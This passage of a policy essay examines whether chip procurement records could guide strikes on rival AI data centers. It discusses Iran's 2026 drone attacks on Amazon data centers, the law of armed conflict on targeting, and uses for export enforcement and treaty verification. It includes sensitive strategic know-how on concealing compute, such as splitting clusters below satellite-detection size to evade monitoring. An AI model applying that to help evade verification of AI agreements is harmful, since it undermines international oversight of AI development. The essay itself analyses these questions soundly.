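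The critics seem to have the better case on procurement records. These records may be good enough to make a government worry that somebody has noticed its clusters, but they are a poor basis for choosing a building to attack on a particular day.

Some researchers want to avoid depending on strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles, a situation it considers dangerously unstable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country's AI industry more resilient instead.

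### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran has already attacked commercial data centers without publishing evidence of what was in them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against targets in neighboring countries. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward.

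Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), confirmed that drones had "directly struck" the two sites in the UAE. It said a nearby strike caused the damage in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes AWS as saying the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the data centers there still weren't working normally on March 11.

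On March 24, AWS confirmed that drone attacks had disrupted its service in Bahrain again, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). SMEX, a digital rights group, describes further damage in Bahrain in April. It also cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

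Iran very probably didn't need procurement intelligence to find Amazon's buildings, although how it found them isn't publicly known. Amazon advertises its cloud services in both countries. It doesn't normally publish street addresses, but a large commercial data center has local staff, contractors and neighbors who know where it is. The attacks are therefore a poor test of whether procurement records could lead to a secret cluster.

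Iran's strikes on data centers show that a state may attack one without proving what it is used for. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies, impose economic costs and use up their air defenses. Almost any prominent American data center in the region would have served those aims. A state trying to stop one AI project would have to be far more selective.

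### What the law requires

A strike on a rival's data center raises two legal questions. The first is whether the state may use force at all, which the UN Charter generally forbids except in self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments today regard training AI as normal and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable.

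The other question is whether the particular building is a lawful target under the law of armed conflict, which binds both sides no matter who started the fighting. According to an article in Just Security, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian, and a second Just Security article adds that a civilian object doesn't have to be critical or essential to be protected.

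Whether a data center is a military objective depends on how the armed forces use it now or will use it later. A contract between the operator and the military isn't enough, because the building itself has to serve military operations. A data center also doesn't qualify just because it once trained a model that soldiers now use. An attacker who learned about a training run only after it ended would therefore need some other ground for calling the cluster a military objective.

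Frontier training fits this test poorly because the military use that an attacker fears may be years away. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war says the advantage need not be immediate but can't be hypothetical or speculative. An attacker would therefore need strong evidence that the rival's armed forces were going to use the cluster. A military tender might provide some, but the Chinese military requests for AI chips that journalists have described in detail are for only a handful at a time.

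Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a building is a military objective must treat it as civilian. But some doubt is unavoidable, and how much is acceptable depends on factors such as the value of the attack and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. A state that believed its survival was at stake would probably accept much more doubt than an outside lawyer would.

Even if the building is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Shared commercial data centers make both duties harder to meet. The same hall may hold military software, a bank's accounts and medical records, and lawyers disagree about how to treat the civilian servers:

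- The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so damage to the civilian servers inside doesn't count as civilian harm.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that damage and try to reduce it. If hacking could cut off the military users without destroying the building, the attacker might have to do that instead.

Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm to civilians outside the data center, such as patients harmed when a medical service fails. Outsiders seldom know which services run in a given data center, and they couldn't find out from procurement records. Hendrycks and colleagues favor putting data centers in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people, but that wouldn't protect people elsewhere who depend on the services.

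Legal opinions on the Gulf attacks differ. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers them likely war crimes. Just Security finds too little public information to judge definitively, but says the strikes were unlawful if no armed forces were using the data centers and future military use wasn't almost certain. The Intercept (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the data centers' use was military, civilian or both.

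Accounts of Iran's reasons for the attack differ. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard asserted that the data centers supported enemy military and intelligence activities. Just Security quotes Iranian state television as saying that the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in such activities. If that was the aim, the attack was unlawful on its face, because an attacker has to establish what a building is used for before striking it.

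### How attacks could dry up the evidence

Using customs or sales data to choose a data center to attack would probably make countries less willing to share it. This is an inference, because there is no public evidence that such data has helped anyone do so. Malaysia may be willing to help the United States catch smugglers, but it has much less reason to help choose targets in China, one of its main data center markets. If its records contributed to an attack, it could stop sharing them or publish less detailed figures. It might also worry about retaliation against its own data centers.

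A server maker whose delivery records were used to target a strike would also find it hard to sell to anyone who feared being attacked next. Chinese companies would have more reason to refuse location checks on their chips. China already restricts foreign access to some of its records, and an attack based on them would probably lead it to restrict many more.

Buyers would have a reason to hide and disperse their chips. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which a country makes its AI development hard to assess, so that an enemy can't judge where and how to strike. A company could split 100,000 H100s among ten sites of about 10 megawatts each, which is roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably reveal. Splitting them among a hundred sites would make each one look much like an ordinary commercial building.

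Spreading a training run across distant sites makes it more complicated and gives it more ways to fail. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected companies to keep training mostly at single sites for another two years, though it wasn't sure. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that progress in algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary.

Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit in making a rival bear these costs, since money spent on protecting data centers from sabotage isn't available for research. That may be true for a while, but a rival that has dispersed its clusters is also harder to monitor, and their plan for a more stable form of deterrence depends on states being able to see each other's projects.

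### Export enforcement and treaty verification

The same records are more useful when a mistake costs less.

| | Export enforcement | Verifying an AI agreement | Military strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence must show | That a buyer may divert controlled goods, or that an exporter broke the law | That a country may have undeclared chips or be breaking the rules | That a particular building is a military objective now |
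| What officials can do if unsure | Ask questions, inspect or refuse a license | Ask for an explanation or an inspection | Keep collecting evidence |
| How much they must find | Enough cases to discourage smuggling | Nearly every cluster the rules cover | The target, and any site that could replace it |
| Result of a mistake | A company loses sales or faces a wrongful charge | A wasted inspection and some loss of trust | Deaths, and possibly a war |

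Export officials can act without knowing where the chips are. A risk of diversion was enough to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof, but only of a past act, so it doesn't matter if the chips have since moved. Customs declarations and invoices are good evidence of such an act, even when they are a year or two old.

Under an AI agreement, a suspicious record would start an inquiry. If a country had bought 50,000 more chips than it declared, inspectors could ask where the extra chips were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the other parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as is done in nuclear nonproliferation. It proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, devices that monitor data traffic, interviews with staff, and whistleblower programs.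 Satellite images and open-source information would only supplement these methods, so no single invoice or image would have to prove a violation.

A country that joined such an agreement would hand over a better list of its data centers than spies could compile, and it would want assurances that nobody would use the list for targeting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a related danger, that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. It suggests that both sides inspect the designs and that the devices have no internet connection. Those precautions would protect what is inside a data center but would not hide its location from inspectors.

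Verification also requires much more complete coverage than a strike does. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in several proposed agreements, and the strictest would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or two ordinary AI servers. Even a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Satellites would not help find it, so inspectors would have to rely largely on sales records and informants. If the agreement also tracked every new chip from the factory onward, inspectors would have to search for hidden clusters only once, when it took effect.
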